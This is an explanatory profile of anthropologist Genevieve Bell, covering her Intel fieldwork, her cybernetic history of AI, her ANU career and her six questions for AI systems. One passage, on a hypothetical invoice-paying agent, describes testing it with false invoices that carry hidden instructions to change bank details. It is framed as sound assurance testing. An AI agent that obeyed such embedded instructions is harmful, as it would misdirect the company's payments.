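# Genevieve Bell on cybernetics, the history of AI and building responsible AI systems

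## Who is Genevieve Bell, and what did she learn at Intel?

Genevieve Bell, born in Sydney in 1967, is an Australian anthropologist who spent 18 years at the American chipmaker Intel studying how people use technology. She later became one of Australia's best-known public voices on artificial intelligence. She argues that engineers and governments building AI should treat it as one system of people, machines, institutions and environment.

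Bell calls her approach cybernetics. The mathematician Norbert Wiener coined the word after the Second World War, from the Greek for "steersman", to name the study of control and communication in animals, machines and societies. Its central idea is feedback, in which a system uses information about its results to adjust what it does. For example, a thermostat switches off the heating once a room is warm. Much of Bell's later work concerns cyber-physical systems, such as lifts, power grids and driverless trains, in which software senses and acts on the physical world.

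Bell's background is in anthropology. Her mother is the anthropologist Diane Bell, and as a child she lived for a time in Aboriginal communities in the Northern Territory. She studied at Bryn Mawr College in Pennsylvania and then at Stanford University, where she completed a doctorate in 1998 on the Carlisle Indian Industrial School. From 1879 to 1918, the United States government sent Native American children to this boarding school to make them give up their own languages and customs.

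Bell was teaching at Stanford when she met an engineer in a Palo Alto bar. She told him she studied people, and he asked why, she recalled in an interview with Alice Gibb for the advisory firm Brunswick. The conversation led to a job in Intel's research laboratories in 1998. In 2005 she started the company's first user experience group, which focused on how products fit into buyers' lives. Intel made her a Fellow, its highest technical rank, in 2008, and a vice president in 2014. Between 2008 and 2010 she also advised the government of South Australia on why people did or did not take up broadband.

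She returned to Australia in 2017 to join the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra, where she founded the 3A Institute and later the School of Cybernetics. She was the university's vice-chancellor from January 2024 to September 2025.

### Making the home strange

Bell worked as an ethnographer at Intel. Ethnographers spend time with a group of people, observe and ask about their daily lives, and write about how those people make sense of their lives. Technology companies usually pay for this work to learn what customers need. For a two-year project, Bell interviewed households in 19 cities across India, Malaysia, Singapore, China, Indonesia, South Korea and Australia.

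In *Making by Making Strange* (2005), Bell, Blythe and Sengers put such fieldwork to a different use because they wanted designers to examine themselves. Everyone has lived in a home, so people who design for the home rarely notice what they take for granted about it. They proposed defamiliarization, a term the Russian critic Viktor Shklovsky introduced in 1917 for describing a familiar thing as if for the first time. In a classic anthropological example from 1956, Horace Miner described the Nacirema, a people who thought the human body ugly and kept a shrine in every house to fight its decay. The reader gradually works out that "Nacirema" is "American" spelled backwards and that the shrine is the bathroom cabinet.

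Bell and her colleagues also examined the American kitchen through its history. In the early 19th century, families handed down recipes with rough quantities and left the rest to a cook with a lifetime of practice. Later the scientific cooking movement, which Fannie Farmer promoted, standardized measurements and campaigned in schools against ethnic cooking as unscientific and unhealthy. Packaged food and national brands followed. Bell and her colleagues argued that by the time computers reached the kitchen, designers had come to think of cooking as an industrial process with one correct procedure.

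Bell and her co-authors used the example of a mixer that the appliance company Sunbeam was planning. It would sense which buttons the cook pressed, check them against the recipe and report any mistake. It was part of a set of connected devices that included a scale that could alert the refrigerator when its owner was gaining weight, so that the refrigerator could deliver a lecture each time the door opened. They granted that a beginner might welcome some help, but objected to the assumption that the device should be in charge of the cook. They concluded that home technology should support what people do without constraining it more than necessary, especially when the activity matters to them emotionally.

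The Asian fieldwork also challenged the assumption that a product has one user. The Mok family in Singapore had bought two adjoining flats and knocked down the wall between the kitchens so that three generations could live together and look after the oldest. In Guangzhou, the parents of a second-grade girl watched English lessons on disc with her every night and checked her homework, because the teacher scolded the parents if its quality slipped. A computer in such a home served the whole family's ambitions, no matter who was using it. The authors concluded that designers should often plan for a household or an extended family, and that ideas of privacy and security built around the individual might not apply there.

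Bell and her colleagues acknowledged the limits of stories like these. They wrote that defamiliarization is "explicitly not a scientific method" and that its main purpose is not to understand real users better. Their English material came from seven members of one extended family, in a study that Daewoo Electronics funded. They also announced that British men do about twice as much housework as women, then admitted that they had reversed the statistics, and asked what an iron would look like if its makers had mostly men in mind. This is an effective way to make designers think, but it cannot show that a refrigerator designed for three generations would suit the Moks better than an ordinary one.

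The advice also has two aims that can conflict. Bell and her colleagues wanted users to control their own activity, but they also invited designers to change users' habits, for instance by making appliances that unsettle the division of housework between men and women. The article gives no rule for deciding which habits a product should respect and which it should try to change. Designers still took up the advice, and the citation index Scopus lists 377 citations for the article.

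### Mess and mythology

Bell next challenged a whole research field, ubiquitous computing, which aimed to spread computers through everyday objects and places. It began in the late 1980s at Xerox PARC, a corporate laboratory in California. Its best-known statement is "The Computer for the 21st Century", a 1991 *Scientific American* article by the PARC researcher Mark Weiser. In *Divining a Digital Future* (2011), Bell and the computer scientist Paul Dourish asked why researchers well into the 21st century were still describing the future in Weiser's terms. They had worked out the core of the argument in an earlier journal article.

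Two words in the book's subtitle, "mythology" and "mess," are central to its argument. Dourish and Bell use "mythology" to mean the stories that motivate a technology, about what it will do for people, where it will go and which needs it will meet. They aren't calling these stories false. "Mess" is the practical reality, which includes the cables, clamps and duct tape behind any wall panel, as well as the regulators, standards committees and marketing departments involved. It also includes disagreement, since different groups never settle on a single view of what a technology is or does.

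For the earlier article, Dourish and Bell had gone through the papers from the field's conference. Of the 108 published between 2001 and 2004, 47 per cent were oriented towards a technological future presented as close and inevitable. Nearly a quarter of those from 2001 to 2005 cited Weiser's founding articles, written when Intel's newest processor ran at 25 megahertz. Dourish and Bell thought that always treating the future as about to arrive made what people were already doing with computers look out of date and not worth studying. It also meant researchers could leave the awkward problems to whoever had to install the system later.

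Singapore was their main evidence that the future had already arrived. In 1992, six months after Weiser's article, its government published a plan to connect nearly every home, school and workplace. By the end of 2004, 92 per cent of the population had a mobile phone, and people called taxis by texting a code for their location. In 1998 the transport authority had opened an electronic road pricing system, the first in the world. Each car carried a radio unit and a smart card, illuminated boards showed the current price of entering the business district, and the system charged the toll as the car entered. Within a year, individual cars were making noticeably fewer trips into the district.

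Other uses had little to do with the efficient offices Weiser had in mind. During the SARS epidemic of 2003, the Singaporean government helped set up online shrines so that Chinese families could honour their ancestors at the spring festival of Ching Ming without crowding into cemeteries. The same government filtered the internet, which many Singaporeans thought proper but foreign observers took as further proof of a controlling state. In South Korea, gaming arcades multiplied even as families bought computers, because Koreans regard the home as too private for entertaining friends.

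Weiser, though, expected computers to recede into the background of life. A review in the journal Leonardo summarized the prevailing view that his vision still seemed unfulfilled because devices did not work well together, needed a lot of upkeep and often broke down. Dourish and Bell answered that all infrastructure has these problems. Railways and airlines are still patchy after many decades, and they run only because people keep repairing and coordinating them. Their argument implies that a seamless network will never exist.

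The education technologist Stephen Downes, commenting on the article, doubted that the argument could be sustained, though he accepted that it worked against the more pristine versions of the vision. Singapore had ubiquitous computing by 2004 if the term means computers everywhere, but the case is weaker if it means computers that cooperate without anyone noticing them. Singapore is also an odd example of messy infrastructure. Dourish and Bell themselves described its transport technology as "almost seamless", and the government had built it by following a plan with dated milestones. A small, rich island with a strong state had come fairly close to the tidy future that they called a chimera. This doesn't undermine their advice to study what people already do with computers, but it makes the claim that infrastructure can never be seamless harder to defend. An information scientist recommended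 the book for teaching but complained that it lacked a coherent account of information itself, as distinct from the technology that carries it.

### Big data and robots

From 2010 Bell directed a new research group at Intel that worked on smart transport, imaging and big data. The group also studied fear and wonder as responses to technology. By then Bell and Dourish had written "Resistance is Futile", an essay in which they read science fiction alongside research on ubiquitous computing. Later writers have credited the essay with helping to start design fiction, the practice of inventing imaginary products to think about the future.

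In her talks from these years, Bell applied her critical reading of technology to new subjects. "The Secret Life of Big Data", a chapter in the 2015 collection *Data: Now Bigger and Better!*, grew out of these talks. In 2016 she gave a keynote on AI and human connection at a conference run by the technology publisher O'Reilly.

Bell's anthropological approach is clearest in her view of robots. She told Gibb about a room full of very clever people who said that robots would inevitably kill everyone. She asked where the idea came from. People who grew up on science fiction already know a story in which the machine understands us and then destroys us, so a new machine that talks seems both uncanny and familiar. She said those stories were a way of playing out anxieties and should not be mistaken for forecasts. This is the mythology argument again, and it has the same limit. The history of a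 fear can explain why it spreads easily, but people may also have good reasons for it that are unrelated to films.

At Intel, she also learned about working with people unlike herself. She told Gibb she had enjoyed being on teams of engineers who "never looked or sounded like me", because nobody there could rely on shorthand.

### Vice-chancellor

In August 2024 Bell proposed cutting A$250 million from ANU's annual costs. In October she announced a restructure, Renew ANU, citing a projected deficit of more than A$200 million. She asked staff to forgo a 2.5 per cent pay rise, and 88 per cent of voters refused. College deans later lost confidence in her, though accounts differ on how many. She resigned on 10 September 2025.

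The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) published its final report in June 2026. It agreed that the university's main income was not keeping up with its costs, but found no immediate financial crisis. It concluded that the ANU council had approved the savings target without clear evidence that the target was necessary or achievable. By February 2026 the programme had cost A$35.9 million, against reported annual salary savings of A$74.8 million. The council denied having misunderstood the problem. According to a later analysis reported in Times Higher Education's *ANU council ‘dysfunction’ sparked regulator’s crackdown* (2026), the council rubber-stamped the plan because of a "don't argue" culture.

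Bell also faces an allegation about an academic promotion she approved as vice-chancellor. According to the student newspaper Woroni, which relied on reporting in *The Saturday Paper*, she received a notice in January 2026 alleging serious misconduct, including that she had overruled the university's promotions committee. The university suspended her from her professorship and barred her from campus. The suspension was overturned in February and she returned. The investigation is continuing, according to the latest available press accounts.

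## Why does she begin the story of AI before 1956 and outside America?

Most histories of artificial intelligence begin with the Dartmouth workshop, held at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire in the summer of 1956. A University of Sydney (2024) article compares it to a Big Bang from which machine learning and neural networks came. Bell argues that the workshop took its subject from an older, broader discussion of machines and society and dropped much of what made that discussion valuable. She wants people who build AI to return to the older questions. She also looks for new ones in places that the American story omits, including London, Tokyo and a river in New South Wales.

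She gives her fullest account in *Touching the future* (2021), an essay in Griffith Review. In a 2017 talk, *Talking to Artificial Intelligence*, she treated AI as a cultural category as well as a technical agenda, because people imagined smart machines long before anyone could build one.

### From the Macy Conferences to Dartmouth

Cybernetics took shape at the Macy Conferences, ten meetings held in the United States between 1946 and 1953. Mathematicians and engineers met psychiatrists, biologists and anthropologists to discuss memory, child development, computation and the consciousness of octopuses. The anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson helped organize the meetings. The atomic bomb had just shown how far a technology could alter the natural world, so in Bell's account, Mead and her contemporaries wanted a theory of computing systems that included people, culture and the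 environment.

The Dartmouth proposal of 1955 had a narrower aim. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories wrote it to ask the Rockefeller Foundation for money. They started from the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves.

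Bell objects that this agenda left out "people, culture and a sense of the broader world". A machine could meet all four goals regardless of who owned it or how it affected its surroundings. Some of the founders had taken part in the wider debate, so she doesn't say they were unaware of it. In the *Artificial Intelligence* episode of the podcast Seriously Social, she called Dartmouth a "distillation" of ten years of earlier conversations and said that researchers and companies had pursued the same goals ever since.

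Her essay also draws attention to who was at the workshop, describing a photograph that Gloria Minsky, Marvin's wife, took there of seven fairly young white men sitting on a lawn. Bell, Broad and colleagues (2022) likewise began their study, *Gender and Artificial Intelligence*, with what came before the field had a name.

The last step of the argument is that if the questions engineers ask shape the machines they build, then engineers who ask about people and places should build different machines. Bell's best example is Doug Engelbart, an electrical engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, who wanted computers to augment human intelligence and help people work together. In 1968 he and his team demonstrated word processing, hypertext, real-time collaboration and the mouse in a 90-minute presentation in San Francisco. Engelbart had a different aim from the AI researchers of his day, and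 he built something close to the personal computer. Bell likes to imagine him visiting an exhibition about cybernetics, but she doesn't show that he took his aim from the field.

### How much did AI leave behind?

Like Bell, the linguist Emily Bender thinks the new field turned away from cybernetics. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she calls the name "artificial intelligence" a marketing term. She argues that McCarthy and his co-authors needed a label that would hold together a mixed set of problems, appeal to their funder and distance them from Norbert Wiener's circle. McCarthy gave another reason in a 1987 text in the SAILDART archive. He and Shannon had edited a collection of papers under the modest title *Automata Studies*, and he found many of the submissions pedestrian. For the summer project, he wanted a name that stated the ambition openly.

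The ideas of AI and cybernetics were harder to separate than their names. A neural network is a program made of many simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, that learns by changing the strengths of the connections between them. Warren McCulloch, who chaired the Macy Conferences, had published a mathematical model of such units with Walter Pitts in 1943. Today's language models are neural networks, and they are trained through feedback. A program measures the error in the network's output and adjusts the connections to reduce it.

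In *Cybernetics, Automata Studies, and the Dartmouth Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, the historian Ronald Kline (2011) used unpublished archives to examine the origins of the Dartmouth workshop, and described the relationship between cybernetics and AI as complex. Writing in the History of Anthropology Review, the anthropologist Samuel Collins, who draws on Kline's later work, traces today's AI models partly to people who attended the Macy Conferences. He credits Wiener and two colleagues with work on neural nets, and Shannon with information theory. Shannon also co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, and Bender notes that its topics included neural networks. In *Chatbots*, Slater traces the chatbot to psychologists in the same postwar cybernetics movement.

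For some decades after 1956, most AI researchers preferred programs that manipulated symbols according to explicit rules. Researchers later returned to neural networks, which became the basis of the field, but they did not resume the Macy discussions of culture and environment. This supports Bell's claim that AI lost those questions. It also suggests that using cybernetic methods does not by itself lead engineers to ask them.

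The Macy Conferences had only limited success in bringing culture into the theory. Collins found that Mead and Bateson, who attended all ten, talked a great deal and often supplied counterexamples from their fieldwork. When the psychiatrist Lawrence Kubie made a sweeping generalization, Mead answered that some other cultures lacked the contrast he was drawing, but he carried on regardless. In 1950 J.C.R. Licklider, who later helped design the computer network ARPANET, presented a technical paper on how much distortion makes speech unintelligible. Mead turned the discussion to translation, and to why some people regard any European language as just one more to learn but Japanese as something else entirely.

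Collins values these interruptions because they kept the group from reducing everything to information. But he admits that it is hard to see any anthropology in the technologies that followed, and that cybernetics had faded from anthropology by the 1970s. Mead remembered the meetings as the most interesting she had attended "because nobody knew how to manage this thing yet". The drawback of that freedom was that the participants may never have reached a consensus on anything. The Dartmouth group left out a great deal, but it gave researchers definite goals, which may help explain why its programme lasted.

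### Cybernetic Serendipity

Bell finds some of the missing questions among artists. In 1968 the curator Jasia Reichardt opened Cybernetic Serendipity, an exhibition of computer music, poetry, images and sculpture, at the Institute of Contemporary Arts in London. She spent three years organizing it, and as many as 60,000 people came.

One exhibit was the *Colloquy of Mobiles* by Gordon Pask, a British cybernetician. Pask hung up a group of machines that turned towards each other in response to lights and sounds. Visitors were part of the system he designed, and could redirect the light with small mirrors. The machines could not interpret the resulting patterns, as Collins explains, so Pask relied on the visitors to find meaning in them and to make patterns they liked.

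Bell's favourite exhibit was *Return to Square*, a print by Japan's Computer Technique Group in which a square gradually becomes a woman's profile and then a square again. Students of architecture, design and engineering had founded the group, and its members promised in their manifesto to restrain the computer "from serving established power". They also wanted to work out with artists and scientists how people should live in the computer age, which is close to what Bell thinks the Dartmouth proposal lacked.

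Bell stresses that AI had business and military backers from the start, but so did this exhibition. IBM and the US State Department helped pay for it, and participants included Boeing, General Motors and a US Air Force laboratory. Such backing therefore cannot be the whole reason the Dartmouth agenda was narrow. It is also easier to ask broad questions in a gallery, because a sculpture doesn't have to work reliably for millions of people.

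### Australian computing

Bell gave the 2017 Boyer Lectures, a series of talks by prominent thinkers on Australia's public radio network, ABC Radio National. Her series was called *Fast, Smart and Connected*. According to the ANU record of the lectures, she wanted to correct a lack of public understanding of Australia's role in the history of computing. She drew on interviews with pioneers, recordings sent in by the public and her own experience.

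In the first lecture, "Where it all began", Bell explained why she had come home and discussed Australia's part in building the digital world. "Dealing lightning with both hands" was about how personal computers and the internet had changed people's lives and their sense of what was possible. In "All technology has a history (and a country)", she used the typewriter, the robot and electricity to argue that new technologies change life, but rarely in the ways people expect. She recorded the final lecture, "How to build our digital future", before an audience in Sydney on 21 October 2017.

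That lecture offered a plan for Australia, and Bell made four proposals in an article from the same year, which the website Rise Up Times republished:

- Train new kinds of practitioners to manage and regulate data-driven systems, and stop favouring science and engineering over other disciplines in research funding.
- Invest in public discussion of the ethics of these technologies, perhaps through a new institute.
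- Hold algorithms to account. Bell asked whether Australia should test them before release, as it does new drugs, and review those that foreign companies build.
- Build Australian algorithms that reflect values such as fairness and social justice.

She feared that Australia would otherwise become "just another colony of some transnational, commercial empire". She acknowledged that Australians were still arguing about what their values were. That disagreement makes the fourth proposal hard to turn into a specification.

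Australia's first computer, CSIRAC, is good evidence that computing began in more than one place. Trevor Pearcey and Maston Beard started work on it in Sydney in 1947 and ran its first program in November 1949. It was the fifth electronic computer in the world to store its own program, and Museums Victoria's *CSIRAC* page calls it the oldest intact first-generation electronic computer. The University of Melbourne's *CSIRAC* page describes the work as largely independent of developments in Europe and the United States. CSIRAC is weaker evidence for Bell's claim, in Dovetail's *The past, present, and future of technology with Genevieve Bell*, that a technology carries with it the place it came from. Pearcey was a British physicist who had arrived only in 1945, and the team used valves and pulse techniques from wartime radar. They worked independently, but with parts similar to those used overseas,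 and built a broadly similar kind of machine.

Bell's chair at ANU is named after Florence Violet McKenzie, Australia's first female electrical engineer, who taught Morse code to thousands of people during the Second World War. McKenzie's career shows that a communication system depends on trained people as much as on equipment, and she represents a part of engineering history missing from the Dartmouth photograph.

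Bell has also told the story of the Overland Telegraph Line, completed in 1872. Its single wire ran on about 36,000 poles from Adelaide to Darwin, where it met an undersea cable from Java. In her speech *Lessons from our pre-history* (2022), she said that history gives better questions rather than answers. In *Re/telling stories of the Overland Telegraph Line* (2023), she called systems such as railways and telegraphs "blueprints" because they had also brought new kinds of company and new ideas about government and empire. She named two Aboriginal people, Kukari and Yurkungangku, alongside Charles Todd, the official in charge of the line.

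Bell and her colleague Andrew Meares brought the artistic and Australian histories together in *Australian Cybernetic: a point through time*, an exhibition the ANU School of Cybernetics staged in Canberra from 22 November to 7 December 2022. It included more than 100 works and linked the London show to a 1975 Canberra festival and to the present. The exhibition programme, *Australian Cybernetic* (2022), describes how the dancer Philippa Cullen and her collaborators built pressure-sensitive floors for the 1975 festival. The dancers' movements changed the pitch of the music, so dancers and machines formed a feedback loop. One of the recent works, Kate Crawford and Vladan Joler's *Anatomy of an AI System*, mapped the minerals, labour and data behind an Amazon Echo speaker. The exhibition showed that Australians had experimented with cybernetic ideas nearly 50 years earlier, and that artists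 could reveal the parts of an AI system that its users never see.

### The Brewarrina fish traps

Bell's main example is much older than any computer. The Brewarrina fish traps, or Baiame's Ngunnhu, are a set of dry-stone walls, built without mortar, in the Barwon River in northern New South Wales. ICSF, an organization that supports fishworkers, describes 12 teardrop-shaped pools spread over half a kilometre. People herded fish in through small openings and quickly closed the gaps with rocks, while water could still flow through. The walls resisted damage from fast floods, and they varied in height so that some pens would work whether the river was high or low. Bell adds that some pens kept fish alive in cool running water.

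The Ngemba people are the custodians of the fish traps. In their tradition, the ancestral being Baiame revealed the design and, according to UTS's *Aboriginal fish traps* page, entrusted the traps to them, though neighbouring nations used them too. Eight groups gathered there, and up to 3,000 people lived in the area before colonization, according to Global Voices' *Australia's Brewarrina fish traps may be the oldest human construction* (2026). CAUL OER Collective's *Engineering with Country* records that the Ngemba still maintain the surviving parts and the knowledge of how to use them. Aboriginal people use the word "Country" to mean a place together with its people, living things, law, stories and obligations.

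When Bell visited in December 2018, the region was in drought and weeds choked the river. She came to think that the system around the traps mattered more than the traps. Each generation had to learn how the river and the fish behaved, repair the walls and teach the next generation to do the same. On the podcast she said that people took only enough fish to feed those who had gathered. She called the system sustainable, safe and responsible, and suggested bringing those qualities into the 21st century.

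This gives her three standards for AI: it should last, people should commit to maintaining it, and it should suit the place where it operates. A team that applied them to power grid software would plan for repairs and staff training decades ahead, and study local weather and users before choosing a design.

Bell has not always been careful about the traps' age. On the podcast she said people built them 40,000 years ago, but in the essay she reported a debate, with estimates of 4,000, 10,000 and 40,000 years. Her argument holds even if the lowest estimate is right, since no computer system has lasted a century. She also said on the podcast that the last documented use was in 1915, but she wrote in the essay that local Aboriginal people still fish there when they can.

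The site's later history complicates the lesson about endurance. People took many of the rocks for the foundations of nearby buildings and cleared others to make way for paddle steamers, and a concrete weir now stands beside the traps. Generations of good upkeep could not protect the traps once other people controlled the river. According to Sea Gardens' *Baiame's ngunnhu* page, the law that now protects the site could also hinder the community from restoring it, because nobody may alter it without the consent of heritage agencies. Endurance therefore depends on who has authority over a system, which Bell's three standards don't cover.

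Her standards also fit some kinds of AI better than others. The traps served particular communities on one river. A chatbot may serve people in many countries, and its developer may replace it within months, so it has no obvious need to last or to suit a single place. In the same podcast interview, Bell said that designers should plan how to decommission a system because "these things are not built forever". The comparison works best for long-lived infrastructure such as grids, railways and mines, which also provide most of her examples of AI.

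### Consent and control

Three months before she went to Brewarrina, Bell gave a lecture called *Decolonising Artificial Intelligence?* (2018). She used decolonization to challenge the research agenda of 1956, and looked for other histories and ways of knowing from which AI could start. UNSW, the Sydney university that hosted her, called the Dartmouth definition "a product of a particular time and place" in its announcement. In a 2020 article, the scholar Rachel Adams described the lecture as one of the earliest academic uses of the phrase "decolonising AI".

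Anyone who offers Aboriginal engineering as a model for AI also has to ask whether its custodians agree. Michelle Richards, Michael-Shawn Fletcher, who is Wiradjuri, and Anthony Romano raised a related problem in *AI is distorting archaeology and flattening Indigenous Knowledge*, a 2026 article in the University of Melbourne's magazine Pursuit. They object that generative AI systems collect and reuse Indigenous cultural and intellectual property without consent, and strip it of its context. In one example, a Google image search for Australian cultural heritage returned an AI-generated picture of giant stone heads in a red desert, a place that does not exist. They also ask what communities give up when they share knowledge openly and AI systems then appropriate it.

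Bell's use of the fish traps avoids part of this criticism. She names the custodians, tells the story of Baiame and describes the engineering in relation to its river. But crediting people doesn't mean they have consented. Her essay quotes no Ngemba person, and she doesn't discuss whether the Ngemba want the traps to serve as a pattern for AI or what they should receive in return.

The School of Cybernetics worked more directly with Aboriginal people on its 2022 exhibition. Aunty Ellen Trevorrow, a Ngarrindjeri weaver from South Australia, made *Pondi* with Jelina Haines and Bruce Trevorrow, from rushes her family had collected. Pondi is the Murray cod, her totem. She explained in the programme that caring for a totem means caring for the waterways and the whole of Country. She also taught weaving workshops at the school's launch. Matthew Heffernan, a Luritja software developer with a Master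 of Cybernetics, joined the panel at *Animal + Machine = ?*, a podcast recording with Bell on the same day. Both could explain their own knowledge to the school's audience and answer questions.

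## What does she ask of an AI system, and how has she taught others to ask it?

Bell has turned her history into questions for the people who design, buy and regulate AI systems. Bell (2020), in *6 big ethical questions about the future of AI*, a TED talk with nearly two million views, set out six subjects to ask about:

- Autonomy: how far can the system act without instructions from a person?
- Agency: what limits and controls apply to it, and who can override it?
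- Assurance: how does anyone know that it is safe, lawful and worth trusting?
- Interfaces: how do people and other machines deal with it?
- Indicators: what counts as doing well?
- Intent: what is it for, and who decided?

### From three questions to six

Bell's first questions about AI systems concerned autonomy, agency and assurance, which gave the Autonomy, Agency and Assurance Institute (3A Institute) its name. She established it at ANU in September 2017 with Data61, the data science arm of the national science agency CSIRO, according to ANU School of Cybernetics' *Distinguished Professor Genevieve Bell*.

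The other three followed within two years. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Public Sector*, an address to public servants, Bell (2018) was already asking what besides efficiency should count in judging a machine. Bell, Daniell and McLennan (2019) published all six questions that August. They called the question of "purpose", which Bell later called "intent", the most important. They also asked how to decide where a system's boundaries lie, which isn't one of the six questions but affects them all. Someone assessing a lift, for example, has to decide whether the power station counts as part of it.

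Bell's use of "agency" can confuse readers who know AI research, where an agent is usually a program that observes its surroundings and acts to reach a goal. Agency in that sense is an ability the program has, whereas Bell treats it largely as something people grant. She and her colleagues asked whether a system would exert power on behalf of others, bear responsibility and be subject to laws and restrictions. A chess program is an agent in the researchers' sense because it acts to reach a goal, but it has very little agency in Bell's sense because people let it do nothing except play chess.

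One blogger who heard Bell present the first three questions thought that agency and autonomy were the same (Higher Education Whisperer, 2017). He also doubted that any of the three was new, since autonomous weapons had existed for over a century and engineers had always had to decide how safe was safe enough. The Commonwealth Bank faced accusations over some 54,000 cases of money laundering in which its teller machines had processed the cash, and he asked who was responsible. His example supports Bell's distinction between the two ideas. The machines were autonomous because they could take deposits without a clerk, while the dispute was about their agency, meaning whom they acted for and who had to answer for them.

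However, the institute itself blurred the line between autonomy and agency. In 2019 Bell and her colleagues put decisions made without an operator under autonomy, while ANU School of Cybernetics' *About 3A Institute* puts decisions made without human intervention under agency. Two teams using the framework could therefore classify the same problem differently. This matters little in a discussion but would matter if a regulator wanted to compare their answers.

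### The lift

Bell's standard example is the lift in a modern office tower. She told Seriously Social that she began talking about lifts partly because there is no science fiction tradition of killer lifts. In these buildings, people press a button in the lobby, and there are no buttons inside the car. The system tracks everyone's movements, so it can predict, for instance, that certain people go out for coffee at 11.30 and have a lift waiting before they press anything.

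In her TED talk, Bell discussed a lift on Bligh Street in Sydney, which Video Highlight's *6 big ethical questions about the future of AI* describes as an example of partial autonomy. The lift decides where to wait, but passengers choose where to go. Its agency is small because it can only travel up and down, and in many buildings firefighters can take control of lifts with a key.

Part of assurance is the familiar work of inspecting cables and brakes. Bell also includes security, liability, law and whether anyone can explain what the system did under this heading. The building's owner would therefore have to say who can see the records of when each tenant comes and goes, and for how long.

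Bell said in Nutanix's *Shaping the Future of AI Before it Reshapes Us* (2020) that people have a muscle memory of how lifts work and walk in expecting to push something. A lift without buttons inside is therefore unsettling, even if it arrives sooner. She also used the lift to explain indicators. The software has to prioritise either saving energy or moving people quickly, and either could count as success. Engineers need to decide which goal matters before they choose what to measure.

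That choice leads to the question of intent. The owner who pays the electricity bill may want something different from the tenant who is late for a meeting, and someone has to decide whose wishes the software will follow. Bell made the same point about traffic in a 2022 interview for an Intel podcast. A city that times its lights to keep cars moving smoothly gives pedestrians less time to cross, which is hard on anyone with a pram, a suitcase or limited mobility.

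### An AI agent

Bell developed her questions mainly for machines that act on the physical world. AI agents, language models that use other software to carry out tasks, are a harder test of those questions. Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers (the example is not Bell's).

Under autonomy, the company would decide which invoices the agent may pay without approval. Under agency, it would set a spending limit, choose which accounts the agent can reach and name the person who can freeze it. For assurance, staff could send the agent false invoices, including some with hidden instructions to change the bank details. The interface matters to a supplier who disputes a bill and wants to know whether a person is answering. If the main indicator is invoices paid per hour, the agent will score higher by doing fewer checks. On intent, the owners may want a smaller accounts department,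 while its staff may only want less dull work.

The company might plan to have an employee approve each payment. Bell is sceptical of this kind of safeguard. She told Nutanix that when people promise to keep a human in the loop, she wonders which human and which loop they mean. She also said that even a trained expert watching a radar screen struggles to concentrate for more than 20 minutes. In her 2018 address, given just after a driverless car had killed a pedestrian in Arizona, she said that a computer may need a person to step in within microseconds, which nobody can do. An employee approving invoices has more time, but may well stop reading them after several hundred correct ones.

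The example also shows how much easier a lift is to assess. Bell joked that nobody imagines a lift walking out of the building and going to the pub for a beer. The shaft confines the lift, whereas an agent with passwords and an internet connection is limited only by the permissions that someone remembered to set. The company would have to ask about agency again each time it connected the agent to another program or replaced the underlying model. A careful team would find this problem by asking Bell's questions, but would need security expertise to know which permissions to remove.

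### AI as infrastructure

Bell wants designers to look beyond the software. In 2019 she and her colleagues wrote that people build AI systems from natural resources, power them with energy and sell them in markets. Even the lift depends on sensors, a data network, technicians, electricity and the building around it. A chatbot also depends on large buildings full of computers, which need cooling, repairs and a great deal of power.

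People tend to notice infrastructure when it breaks. Bell told Seriously Social that the Australian bushfires of 2019 and 2020 exposed how fragile the electrical grid and phone networks were, and sent people back to landline phone boxes. The pandemic then exposed the fragility of supply chains. She argued that when a technology works so well that people don't notice it, they stop asking who profits from it, whether it is sustainable and who is responsible if it fails.

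In the Intel interview she said that technology can help people manage rivers, cities and a changing climate, but that it also adds to environmental problems. She wanted server farms that use less energy, devices that need fewer scarce materials, and plans for recycling old equipment. Under her framework, a design team would treat these as indicators from the start and consider the whole life of a system, from mining to disposal.

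The owner of a data centre can read the electricity meter, but a business that rents a model over the internet depends on what the supplier chooses to report. Using less energy per task may not reduce total energy use if people run many more tasks.

Bell often compares AI to the steam engine, and says that people have yet to discuss the trains it will drive. On UX Podcast's *Digital anthropology*, she explained that the early steam engine was a two-storey pump that drained mines, and that it took more than a century to become a locomotive. Railways then changed how England kept time, which had little to do with engines. Towns had set their clocks by the sun, but trains sharing a track needed a common time to avoid collisions. The railway companies introduced one, and around 1880 Parliament made it the standard for everyone. Bell asked what AI will change in this way, and said she didn't know.

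Her Australian example of the argument is the Overland Telegraph Line. In a 2022 speech she said that with the telegraph, news from London reached Australia within five minutes instead of at least two and a half months, and that this changed how Australians thought about themselves. She returned to the line on 8 May 2023 in the Ann Moyal Lecture at the National Library of Australia. Her starting point was *Clear Across Australia*, the account of Australian telecommunications by the historian the lecture is named after.

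The ANU School of Cybernetics reported that Bell called the telegraph line a "complex dynamic system" in the lecture. The system included the wire and telegraph equipment, the varied landscapes the line crossed, the government bodies that controlled it, the people who staffed and supplied it, and the overseas networks at its end. The line also ran through the country of First Nations peoples and profoundly affected their lives. An engineer who tested only the wire would have missed all of this. Bell therefore wants people to ask who has power over any large system, who regulates it, and what it does that nobody planned.

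Bell cautioned that the telegraph's history doesn't show what today's technology will do. Historians know what the telegraph and the railways changed because they are looking back, while a designer has to guess what a new technology will change. On the podcast, she said she wasn't sure that George Stephenson, the railway engineer, could have foreseen that he was changing time, or that he should have had to, but she thought someone in the system might have foreseen it.

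### Training people to ask

Bell set out to train a new kind of engineer. According to Computerworld's *What is it going to feel like when technology is making decisions*, she told a 2018 business conference that the world already had electrical and computer engineers, and asked what came next. She proposed a new branch of engineering that would take AI "safely, sustainably and responsibly" to a large scale. Its early aims, listed in ANU's research repository, included a distinctive set of critical questions and a first wave of certified practitioners.

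Bell's institute began teaching a master's programme in early 2019, before the curriculum was finished, and adapted it during the year. Nutanix compared this approach to Silicon Valley's. Microsoft, the accounting firm KPMG and the bank Macquarie Group supported the programme, according to Wikipedia. The staff included anthropologists, physicists, journalists and policy experts as well as engineers, and they worked in places such as automated mines, the Great Barrier Reef and Shakespeare's birthplace. Bell said students learned to trace large technical systems back to the people and places they came from. By the time of the TED talk, the institute had admitted two groups of master's students and one of doctoral students.

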